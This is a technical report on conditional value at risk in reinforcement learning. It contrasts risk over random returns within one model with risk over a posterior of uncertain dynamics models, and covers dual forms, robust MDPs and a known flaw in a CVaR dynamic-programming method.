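# CVaR over uncertain dynamics models versus CVaR of random returns in reinforcement learning

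## Two kinds of uncertainty and the places where CVaR can be applied

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Most algorithms aim for the highest average reward. When rare failures can do serious harm, as with a self-driving car or a medical treatment, researchers often replace the average with a measure of risk. A common choice is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Researchers adopted it from finance.

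CVaR can be applied to two kinds of uncertainty in reinforcement learning. The environment may be random, so a good policy sometimes gets a low return. The agent may also be unsure how the environment works, so a policy that looks good may be poor. Some methods use CVaR to focus on the worst random returns under one assumed dynamics model, while others use it to focus on the worst models among those consistent with the data. The two objectives differ by little more than where the expectation is taken, yet they can lead to opposite choices.

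### Models, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a starting state, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. One run of the policy is an episode, and the return is the total reward of that episode,

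$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ may give later rewards less weight. Higher is better. Because transitions are random, $G$ is a random number even when the policy never changes.

The agent usually has to estimate $T$. In model-based reinforcement learning, it fits a dynamics model, typically a neural network, to recorded transitions, and then plans or trains a policy inside that model. The single model in which a policy trains is called its nominal model. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) describe the standard failure of this approach, called model exploitation, in which the policy settles on actions for which the model wrongly predicts high reward. The danger is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to check the prediction.

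An agent can instead keep several candidate models. In the Bayesian version, it starts with prior probabilities over models $M$ and updates them on data $D$ by Bayes' rule, $P(M \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M)\,P(M)$, to get a posterior over models. This posterior can't be computed exactly for large problems, so researchers commonly approximate it with an ensemble of networks fitted to the same data. Rigter and colleagues treat the members of their ensemble as equally probable. How well the disagreement among such networks reflects the agent's actual uncertainty about the dynamics has to be measured.

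### CVaR and its level

Let $Z$ be any random quantity of which more is better, with cumulative distribution $F$. Its value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}$. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define the CVaR as the average of these quantiles up to $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du .$$

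The level $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes, starting from the worst, that enters the average. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR averages the worst fifth of outcomes, and at $\alpha = 1$ it equals the mean. A smaller $\alpha$ means more caution. Some papers use the opposite convention and write 0.95 where this report writes 0.05.

For a continuous distribution, the CVaR is the mean of $Z$ given that $Z$ is at or below its value at risk. This formula fails when individual values of $Z$ have positive probability, as they do whenever the posterior contains only a few models. Suppose $Z$ equals 2 with probability 0.2 and 12 with probability 0.8. The worst 40% of outcomes contains all of the 2s and an equal weight of 12s, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ is 7. The formula gives 10 because the value at risk is 12, so it averages over all outcomes.

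The risk penalty is the gap between the expected value and the CVaR, here 10 − 7 = 3, and it measures how much caution an objective adds. CVaR also equals an expectation under adversarially shifted probabilities, and the theorems on model error use this equivalence as their starting point.

### Splitting the variance of the return

Suppose an agent holds a posterior over models and commits to one policy. Its uncertainty about the return then has two layers: which model is true, and what happens in it. The law of total variance separates them:

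$$\text{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{M}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\text{Var}(G \mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

The total variance of the return $G$ is the average variance within a model $M$ plus the variance of the model means. The variance within one model is $\mathbb{E}[G^2 \mid M] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid M]^2$, and averaging over models gives $\mathbb{E}[G^2] - \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]^2\big]$. The variance of the model means is $\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]^2\big] - \mathbb{E}[G]^2$. Adding the two cancels the shared term and leaves $\mathbb{E}[G^2] - \mathbb{E}[G]^2$, which is the total variance.

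Epistemic uncertainty, also called parametric uncertainty in older work, is uncertainty about which model is true, and data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, formerly called internal, is the randomness of the environment itself, which remains even when the model is known exactly. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment for each. Internal variance is how much the total reward differs between many runs that start from the same state and follow the same policy in a fully known model. Parametric variance is how much the computed values differ when the data are collected many times and a new model is estimated each time.

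The two terms behave differently as data arrive. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a biased coin whose probability of heads, $p$, the agent learns from flips. Epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about $p$, falls as flips accumulate, while the randomness of each flip does not change. With a uniform prior on $p$ and $n$ flips observed, $1/(n+3)$ of the variance of the next flip is epistemic. This share is one third before the first flip and 1% after 97 flips.

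*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) checks its estimators against two extremes: with no data, all the variance should be epistemic, and with infinite data, all of it should be aleatoric. The second always holds if the true model is a candidate and the data can single it out. The first depends on the prior, and holds only if every candidate model is deterministic. For the coin above, two thirds of the variance is aleatoric under a uniform prior before any data is collected, because almost every candidate coin can land either way.

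The split also depends on the candidate models. If every candidate makes the same mistake, the epistemic term is zero even though the agent is wrong. This is misspecification, meaning that none of the candidates matches the true dynamics. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), which carries out the derivation above for value estimates, presents the epistemic and aleatoric labels as an interpretation of the identity.

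### Three objectives

With two layers of randomness there are three natural places to apply CVaR. Write $\hat M$ for the nominal model.

| Objective | Formula | What varies inside the CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Return CVaR | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G \mid \hat M\big)$ | random events within one model |
| Epistemic CVaR | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big)$ | the model |
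| Joint CVaR | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,M \sim P(M \mid D),\; G \sim P(G \mid M)}\big(G\big)$ | the model and the random events |

Return CVaR is the classical objective in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, and it requires the agent to choose a model beforehand. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines the epistemic version. It takes the policy's expected return in each model, which averages out the randomness in returns, and then averages these expected returns over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of models. These are the models in which the policy does worst, and they can be quite likely, although the paper describes them as the least likely. They also change with the policy, since one policy may do badly in a model where another does not.

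Rigter and colleagues (2021) optimise the joint version and note that earlier work on epistemic risk took the expected value within each model. For the same policy and level $\alpha$, joint CVaR is never higher than epistemic CVaR. Joint CVaR is the lowest mean return over any share $\alpha$ of all pairs of model and episode, and epistemic CVaR is the mean over one such share, which contains every episode in the worst models.

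Joint CVaR responds to both uncertainties, but uncertainty about the model has little effect on it when the environment is noisy. Suppose the return within each model is normal with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the mean return is normally distributed across models with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. The risk penalty at $\alpha = 0.2$ is then $1.40\,\sigma_A$ for return CVaR in the central model, $1.40\,\sigma_E$ for epistemic CVaR, and $1.40\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$ for joint CVaR. Rigter and colleagues (2022) prove the joint formula for the value of a single transition. With $\sigma_A = 10$ and $\sigma_E = 1$, the joint penalty is 14.07, compared with 14.00 if the agent knew the model perfectly.

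Averaging the candidate models into one and computing return CVaR there gives the same answer as joint CVaR for a single step, but not over several steps, because the averaged model in effect draws a new candidate at every step. Rigter and colleagues (2021) noticed this effect in a six-round betting game in which the agent does not know its chance of winning and has a Beta(10/11, 1/11) prior on it. In the averaged model, the agent loses each round independently with probability 1/11, so the probability of six straight losses is below one in a million. Under the joint objective, the chance of winning is drawn once and held for the whole game, and the probability of six straight losses is about 1.9%.

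Static risk, as in the formulas above, applies CVaR once to the outcome of the whole episode. This is easy to interpret, but an agent may rank the same options differently partway through the episode. Nested risk removes that inconsistency by applying the measure again at every step to the value of what follows, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. Rojas and Lee (2025) explain this trade-off in *Ergodic Risk Measures* and add that papers in the field tend to use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably.

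### Two actions

The two objectives can disagree even in a one-step problem. Action A gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the agent knows these probabilities. Action B gives a fixed reward that the agent does not know, with posterior probability 0.8 that it is 12 and 0.2 that it is 2. Let $\alpha = 0.2$.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 10 |
| Aleatoric variance | 100 | 0 |
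| Epistemic variance | 0 | 16 |
| Epistemic CVaR | 10 | 2 |
| Return CVaR in the most probable model | 0 | 12 |
| Joint CVaR | 0 | 2 |

A planner that maximises expected return rates A and B equally. A planner that maximises epistemic CVaR chooses A, because A has an expected return of 10 in both models, while B returns 2 in the model that makes up the worst fifth of the posterior. A planner that maximises return CVaR in the most probable model chooses B, which returns a certain 12, while A returns 0 in its worst fifth of outcomes. It would also choose B if trained in the other model, where B returns a certain 2. In both cases it chooses the action whose return depends on which model is correct, without accounting for that uncertainty.

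The joint planner also chooses B, even though it accounts for model uncertainty. It compares 2 with 0, and the coin flip in A is the greater risk in a single try.

### One episode or many

That last comparison changes if the agent repeats its choice. Fix a policy, run it for $n$ episodes that are independent given the model, and consider the average return $\bar G_n$. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\bar G_n) = \text{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_M\big[\text{Var}(G \mid M)\big].$$

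Only the aleatoric term shrinks with $n$. Independent bad luck averages out, and a wrong model is wrong every time.

In the example, an agent that plays A for twenty episodes averages 2 or less with a probability of about 0.0002. An agent committed to B averages 2 with probability 0.2, however long it plays. If joint CVaR is applied to the average over episodes, the ranking reverses after three episodes, when A has a CVaR of 2.5 and B has a CVaR of 2. At twenty episodes, A's CVaR is 6.9. Anyone using joint CVaR therefore has to specify whether the outcome of interest is one episode or a long run of episodes.

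Mannor and colleagues studied a case of the second kind, a mail-order firm deciding which of 1.72 million customers should get a catalogue. Whether a given customer buys is highly random, but the firm cares about the average profit per customer, so the internal variance averages out and the parametric variance remains. Their later paper, *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007), also describes the opposite case, in which the owner of a single financial portfolio gets only one draw, so internal variance matters in its own right.

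Researchers in reinforcement learning also disagree about which kind of risk to guard against. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that epistemic risk is more pertinent, for example in autonomous driving, because such systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Rigter and colleagues (2021) describe an automated taxi whose passengers suffer both from unknown traffic and from an unlucky run of red lights, and conclude that the planner should guard against both. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, grants that a criterion that averages over luck is natural when the policy runs many times. The disagreement is largely about whether the loss falls on the operator of a fleet or on the passenger in one car.

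An agent that can learn during deployment can also correct errors in its model. After trying B once, it knows whether B yields 12 or 2, and it can switch. The Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the agent's current beliefs in the state, so the plan accounts for what the agent will learn. Rigter et al. (2021) define their joint objective in this setting. A policy trained offline and then frozen cannot adapt in this way, so the model's error recurs in every episode.

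### Protection and shrinkage

How much each CVaR objective protects a policy against model error, and against which errors, is harder to determine than the two-action example suggests. In that example, the true model was one of two listed candidates, and the epistemic objective used the correct probabilities for both. A real posterior or ensemble may be badly wrong or may omit the true model. Optimizing the CVaR of returns leads to policies that avoid rare disasters within one model, and some of those policies may also hold up when the model is wrong.

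The other question is how long the caution lasts. Let $q$ be the posterior probability that B pays 2. For $q$ up to 0.2, the epistemic risk penalty on B is $40q$. It starts at 8 and vanishes as the evidence rules out the bad model, and the planner switches from A to B once $q$ falls below 0.04. The return CVaR penalty on A stays at 10 however much data arrives. With real data, the uncertainty may shrink slowly. Mannor and colleagues (2004) estimated the firm's future profit per customer, about $5.88, from separate segments of the database. The estimates had a standard deviation of 35 cents with 0.66 million transactions per segment and 16 cents with 16.26 million. The error fell by a little more than half, whereas independent samples would have cut it about fivefold, although the 16-cent figure is rough because the database yields only about ten segments of that size. How fast does each kind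 of caution fade as data accumulate, and does any of it remain in the limit?

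## Theorems on CVaR of the return: how far it protects against a wrong model

CVaR of the return takes the nominal model as given and protects against bad luck within it. This is mathematically the same as protecting against certain errors in the model. The proof starts from a second way of writing CVaR.

### CVaR as the worst reweighting

Imagine an adversary, purely a mathematical device, that may change the probabilities of the outcomes of $Z$ before anyone takes the average. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $\xi$. The new probabilities must still sum to one, and no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$. CVaR is the lowest mean that the adversary can reach:

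$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha,\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1\,\big\}.$$

The adversary lowers the mean by assigning as much probability as the cap allows to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, until the total reaches 1. Outcomes at the cap become $1/\alpha$ times as likely, so the worst outcomes with an original total probability of $\alpha$ receive all the probability, and the new mean is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$. In the earlier example, $Z$ is 2 with probability 0.2 and 12 with probability 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the cap is 2.5, so the adversary raises the probability of 2 from 0.2 to 0.5, and the mean is 7, as before.

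No other weighting gets lower. For any number $z$ and any allowed $\xi$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \;\ge\; z - \mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(z-Z)_+\big] \;\ge\; z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z)_+\big],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first step replaces $Z$ by the smaller of $Z$ and $z$, and the second uses the cap. When $z$ is the value at risk, the right-hand side equals the CVaR.

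### From bad luck to wrong transitions

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, applied this form to whole episodes. The probability of a path through an MDP is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Let the adversary multiply each transition probability at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, keeping every row of the transition table a valid distribution. The probability of the path then changes by the product of the factors, and the adversary's budget is a cap on that product:

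$$\delta_1(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,\delta_2(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T \mid s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\quad\text{on every path.}$$

Their theorem, restated for returns instead of costs, is that the lowest expected return within this budget equals the return CVaR at level $\alpha$. The product of the factors is a weight on paths that lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and averages to one, so it meets the conditions of the dual form.

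In its strongest version this is a guarantee about the real world. Let $\hat M$ be the nominal model and $M^*$ the true one, and suppose that no path the policy can produce is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in $M^*$ as in $\hat M$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M^*] \;\ge\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(G \mid \hat M).$$

The planner needs no prior, no ensemble and no list of models to guard against. A single number, $\alpha$, sets how wrong the transitions may be, and a policy with a high return CVaR has a high lower bound on its expected return in every model within that range. Chow and colleagues therefore proposed CVaR as one framework for both randomness and model error. Rigter and colleagues agree that maximising return CVaR can be interpreted as either aversion to aleatoric uncertainty or robustness to epistemic uncertainty.

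An earlier paper, *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* (Osogami, 2012), proved a similar equivalence for exponential utility, an objective that weights bad returns exponentially. Optimising it amounts to planning against an adversary that may change the transitions freely but incurs a penalty for how far they move from the nominal ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

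Chow and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. The robot receives a penalty of 1 per move and a large penalty for a collision, and at each step has a 5% chance of moving at random. They computed one policy for the best average and another for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.11$, both on the nominal map. Then they shifted each obstacle, with probability 0.5, into a neighbouring cell, and ran each policy 400 times over 20 such maps. The policy optimized for the average failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times, though the CVaR policy's total penalty was about 4% higher on successful runs. That is a large gain for a small increase in penalty, but it comes from one map and one level of $\alpha$.

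The theorem needs one correction, which does not weaken the guarantee. The factor $\delta_t$ depends on the current state and action, but the proof treats every capped weight on paths as a product of such factors. That holds only if $\delta_t$ may also depend on earlier events in the episode. Suppose two fair coins are tossed in turn, each giving reward −1 if it lands heads, and the state before the second toss does not record the first result. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the CVaR of the return is −1.33. To reach it, the adversary must make the second coin certain to land heads after a tail and fair after a head. An adversary that must fix one bias for each coin can lower the expected return only to −1.17. So return CVaR is at least as pessimistic as the worst ordinary model within the budget, and sometimes more so.

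### Events that the nominal model rules out

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can raise an event's probability from a nominal 1% to 10%, but an event with a nominal probability of 0 stays at 0 because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) mentions this property of the weights in passing, but it may be the most serious limit on CVaR's protection against model error. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives probability 0 to any transition missing from the dataset, and a transition with a true probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 independent trials.

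In the extreme case of a deterministic nominal model, each policy has one possible return, which is its CVaR at every $\alpha$. In the earlier choice between a coin flip with known odds (A) and a fixed reward of unknown size (B), the adversary at $\alpha = 0.2$ can make the coin's bad side certain but cannot change B's reward, even though the agent might be wrong about that reward.

Fitting a model with some noise everywhere removes the zero probabilities, but the protection then scales with the noise. For a normally distributed return with standard deviation $\sigma$, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ lies $2.06\,\sigma$ below the mean, so it protects against an error in the expected return of up to that size. CVaR therefore protects least against a model that is confident and wrong, because $\sigma$ is small while the error is large.

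The shifted obstacles in the grid test are a case of this kind. When an obstacle moves into a cell that the nominal map shows as free, entering that cell ends the mission, but the nominal model gives probability 0 to the mission ending there. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the CVaR route had 5 failures and the average-seeking route had more than 120. More likely, the random moves made it risky to pass close to any obstacle, so the CVaR route kept its distance, which also helped when obstacles moved. If the robot had moved without noise in the nominal model, the two routes would have been equally good by either criterion, and the planner would have had no reason to keep clear of obstacles.

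### A fixed budget for the whole episode

For events that the nominal model allows, the cap applies to the probability of the whole path. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary can make a path at most 20 times as likely. If it spreads this increase evenly over 100 steps, the probability of each transition on the path grows by a factor of at most $20^{1/100} \approx 1.03$, for example from 50% to 51.5%.

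The 3% figure understates the protection from return CVaR, because the adversary does not have to spread its budget evenly. It can double the probability of four transitions on a path and stay under the limit of 20, and lowering some probabilities lets it raise others further. Suppose that each of 100 steps carries an independent 5% chance of a slip that costs 1 point. The expected cost is 5, and the mean cost over the worst 5% of episodes is 9.9. The CVaR is therefore at least as high as the expected cost under any true slip rate up to 9.9%, nearly double the nominal rate.

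For a fixed $\alpha$, CVaR gives less protection against a persistent model error as episodes get longer. With 10,000 steps, the nominal model predicts 500 slips, and the worst 5% of episodes average about 545, so the CVaR covers a true slip rate of only up to about 5.45%. A true rate of 6% would produce 600 slips on average, more than the agent had allowed for. This happens because the random variation in the number of slips grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas the extra slips from a wrong slip rate grow in proportion to it.

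The adversary's budget also does not depend on how much data supports each estimate. Suppose the agent estimates one transition at 1% from 1 occurrence in 100 trials, and another at 1% from 100 occurrences in 10,000. The second estimate is far more reliable, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can raise either to 10%. Because more data do not lower this cap, the penalty for return risk does not shrink as the model improves. For the budget to depend on the data, the adversary must reweight the posterior over models instead of the transitions.

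### When the risk is nested

A planner can give the adversary much more power by applying CVaR again at every step. In a robust MDP, the planner specifies a set of possible transition functions and maximises the expected return under the worst of them. Osogami proved that optimising a nested risk measure, built from measures in the same family as CVaR, is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. Chow and colleagues add that the corresponding set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary picks the transitions at each step independently of its choices at other steps. They call this very conservative, because the worst case can occur at every step.

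In the slip example, nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ lets the adversary multiply the slip probability by 20 at each step. A slip becomes certain at every step, so the agent plans for 100 slips in 100 steps, compared with 9.9 under static CVaR. With a milder level of about 0.97 per step, chosen so that the factors multiply to 20 over the episode, the agent would plan for only 5.15 slips, because it could no longer concentrate its caution on the few steps where things go wrong.

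Nesting solves the horizon problem, since the adversary's power at each step no longer depends on the number of steps. But the adversary still can't make an event with probability 0 possible, and the cap on how much it can raise a transition's probability is the same whether the data support that transition well or poorly.

### The planning method and its flaw

The equivalence concerns a policy that someone has already fixed. Finding the best policy is a separate problem, and Chow and colleagues offered a method for it that many later papers adopted. Static CVaR does not split neatly over time, so they added the current risk level $y$ to the state. The function $V(s,y)$ stands for the best CVaR at level $y$ from state $s$ onwards, and in terms of reward the recursion is

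$$V(s,y) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi}\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

with each $\xi(s')$ at most $1/y$. The level keeps the adversary's accounts. If it doubles the probability of a transition and that transition occurs, $y$ doubles, and the remaining budget $1/y$ halves. Because $y$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the method computes $V$ on a grid of levels and interpolates. Chow and colleagues argued that a finer grid brings the answer as close as desired to the true optimum.

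Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a counterexample that needs only one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1 the agent chooses between a gamble, which pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action that pays 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary can set the chance of starting in state 1 anywhere from 0 to 1, and it spends whatever budget remains on the gamble itself. These are the resulting expected returns:

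| Adversary's chance of state 1 | Agent gambles | Agent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

An agent commits to a policy first, and the policy's CVaR is the lowest expected return an adversary can then force by reweighting the probabilities. This is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The recursion reverses the order. The adversary first chooses the probability of state 1, and the agent then takes the better action for that probability. The lowest value the adversary can force in this order is 4, at a probability of 0.6, so the program returns 4, which no policy achieves. The program has swapped the maximum over policies with the minimum over reweightings. A finer grid can't close the gap, because it is present in the exact values.

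The swap can also lead the program to the wrong action. In a second example, with three actions and $\alpha = 0.5$, the program computes a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, though another has a CVaR of 50. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that the failure can occur at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The counterexample leaves the equivalence between CVaR and budgeted transition errors alone. The recursion is still correct for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the adversary's choices, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of that. They also clear the older programs that add the reward accumulated so far to the state. Those programs start from the inequality used above to derive the dual form, which becomes an equality at the best $z$:

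$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z\Big\{z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-G)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed target $z$, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below $z$, which is an ordinary expected-value problem once the state records the reward so far. An outer search then finds the best $z$. Both steps maximise the same objective, so their order doesn't matter. The method needs a state variable with no natural bounds and a separate computation for each $\alpha$.

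This weakens part of the case for return CVaR as a practical tool against model error. Chow and colleagues had pointed out that solving a robust MDP is in general NP-hard (believed to be intractable for large problems) when the adversary's choices at different steps depend on one another. They offered their program as evidence that the budgeted version avoids this difficulty. That evidence no longer holds, which leaves the more cumbersome method based on accumulated reward. Their grid result is still a valid measurement of the policy the program produced, but that policy may not have been CVaR-optimal.

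Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms whose optimality claims fail because the program does, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. One work on the list, by Rigter and colleagues, directly concerns model uncertainty and applies the method to the joint objective. They wrote the problem as a game on the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which an adversary perturbs each transition after the agent acts. The game's state contains the current state, the history and the level $y$. They solved the game approximately with a tree search.

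Recording the history doesn't fix the method, because an ordinary MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP whose prior puts all its weight on one model, so the one-decision counterexample applies directly to the game. Solving the game may therefore overstate the best joint CVaR and yield a suboptimal policy. The counterexample doesn't affect the result that Rigter and colleagues proved for a fixed policy, in which the adversary splits the $1/\alpha$ cap between models and transitions.

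### Where the overestimate comes from

Hau and colleagues identified the invalid swap, and Godbout and Durand traced the resulting error in the program's policy to evaluation. The policy chooses its action by the current level $y$, and they prove that the program's value for such a policy is always at least its true CVaR. They call the difference the CVaR evaluation gap. Because of this gap, anyone relying on the program's value as a floor under performance in a wrong model may set that floor too high. The policy's true CVaR can be estimated by running it many times in the nominal model and averaging the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the returns.

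The gap is zero exactly when one can assign a level to every point of every possible episode so that three conditions hold. The levels must match the adversary's true worst weights on paths, the average level after each transition must equal the level before it, and the policy must take, at the assigned level, the action it actually took. Each condition is easy to meet alone, but in the three-action example they conflict. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent's policy picks action 2 in state 1 if the level is at most 0.5 and action 1 if it is higher. In the program's solution, the adversary leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes action 2. But the worst reweighting for an agent that takes action 2 puts all the probability on state 1, which means a level of 1 there, and at that level the policy prescribes action 1. The program therefore in effect evaluates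 this reweighting as if the agent knew about it and switched to action 1.

A policy that ignores the level has no such conflict, which explains why evaluation works for ordinary policies. Godbout and Durand also show that the method cannot find the best policy for every starting $\alpha$ in one computation, which had been part of its appeal. In the same example, the optimal policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 at level 0.5 but need three different actions there, so no deterministic rule based on state and level can supply all three. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each starting level.

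## Theorems on CVaR over a posterior of models: what it protects against

With return CVaR, the adversary can change a model's transitions by the same factor no matter how much data supports them. A posterior reflects how well the data supports each candidate model, so a planner that applies CVaR over the posterior is most cautious where data is scarce. The planner takes the CVaR of $J(\pi,M)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]$, the expected return of policy $\pi$ if model $M$ is true.

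### From a percentile to an average over the worst models

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, looked for the highest expected return that a policy can guarantee with a given posterior probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big(J(\pi,M)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

At $\alpha=0.05$, the policy earns at least $y$ on average in models that together hold 95% of the posterior, and $y$ is the value at risk of $J$. Maximising it is NP-hard in general, but the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two cases that Delage and Mannor could handle. If only the rewards are uncertain and have a Gaussian prior, standard convex optimisation solves it. If the transitions are uncertain, maximising a simpler objective comes close to the optimum once there are enough observations.

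The percentile does not depend on how bad the models below it are. Action B returns either 2 or 12, depending on which model is true. If the bad model has posterior probability 0.21, the guarantee at $\alpha=0.2$ is 2. At probability 0.19 it jumps to 12, and it would still be 12 if the bad model returned −1000. For the same drop in probability, CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ rises only from 2 to 2.5, and it would be about −949 if the bad model returned −1000. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) criticises the percentile for this reason and for ignoring average performance. It instead maximises a weighted mix of the posterior mean of $J$ and its CVaR.

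Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, express all these criteria as ways of weighting the models, ranked from worst to best for a given policy. Equal weights give the posterior mean, and all the weight on the lowest rank gives the worst case. A percentile puts all the weight on one rank, while CVaR spreads it evenly over the lowest fraction $\alpha$. This is epistemic CVaR, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define as the mean of $J$ over the models where $J$ is at or below its $\alpha$-quantile. For a posterior with few models, their definition needs the correction for ties given earlier.

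Epistemic CVaR can favour a randomised policy. Suppose the action left gives a return of 10 in one model and 0 in the other, right does the reverse, and the models are equally probable. At $\alpha=0.5$, each action has an epistemic CVaR of 0. Tossing a coin between them has an expected return of 5 in both models, so its epistemic CVaR is 5. The objective averages over the coin toss, as it does over other randomness within a model, so it doesn't protect the agent from receiving 0.

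Lobo and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even for the plain posterior mean of $J$. The problem is hard because one policy has to serve several models at once, and CVaR adds to the difficulty. Chen and Bowling approximate the solution with a game in which $N$ models are sampled from the posterior, an adversary keeps the $k$ worst for the current policy, and the policy is then updated to do better on one of those. Their bound on the computation doesn't depend on the size of the adversary's strategy space, but it grows with the number of situations the policy distinguishes. That number can be very large if the policy depends on the full history of the episode.

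### Reweighting the models

The dual form of CVaR applies to models just as it does to paths. The adversary now multiplies the posterior probability of each model by a weight $w(M)$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{M}\big(J(\pi,M)\big)=\min_w\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[w(M)\,J(\pi,M)\big]\;:\;0\le w(M)\le \tfrac1\alpha,\;\mathbb{E}_M[w(M)]=1\Big\}.$$

Lobo and colleagues prove a version of this for their mixed objective, with two guarantees. First, with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$, the policy's expected return in the true environment is no lower than its epistemic CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the value at risk. Second, even if the posterior is wrong, as long as it understates no model's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, the policy's expected return averaged over the correct probabilities is still at least the epistemic CVaR.

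Neither guarantee limits how much the transitions of candidate models may differ. An event that the most probable model rules out can still affect the CVaR if other candidates allow it. For example, if a harmful transition never occurred in 100 trials and its probability has a uniform prior, the posterior mean is about 1% and the average over the worst 5% of models is 3.9%. A planner using epistemic CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ therefore allows for a true rate of 3%, whereas return CVaR in a model fitted to the observed frequencies would treat the transition as impossible.

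Epistemic CVaR also depends on the amount of data. With a uniform prior and $\alpha=0.1$, it allows for 4.9% when the 1% estimate comes from 100 trials and 1.2% when it comes from 10,000. Return CVaR at the same level allows for 10% in both cases.

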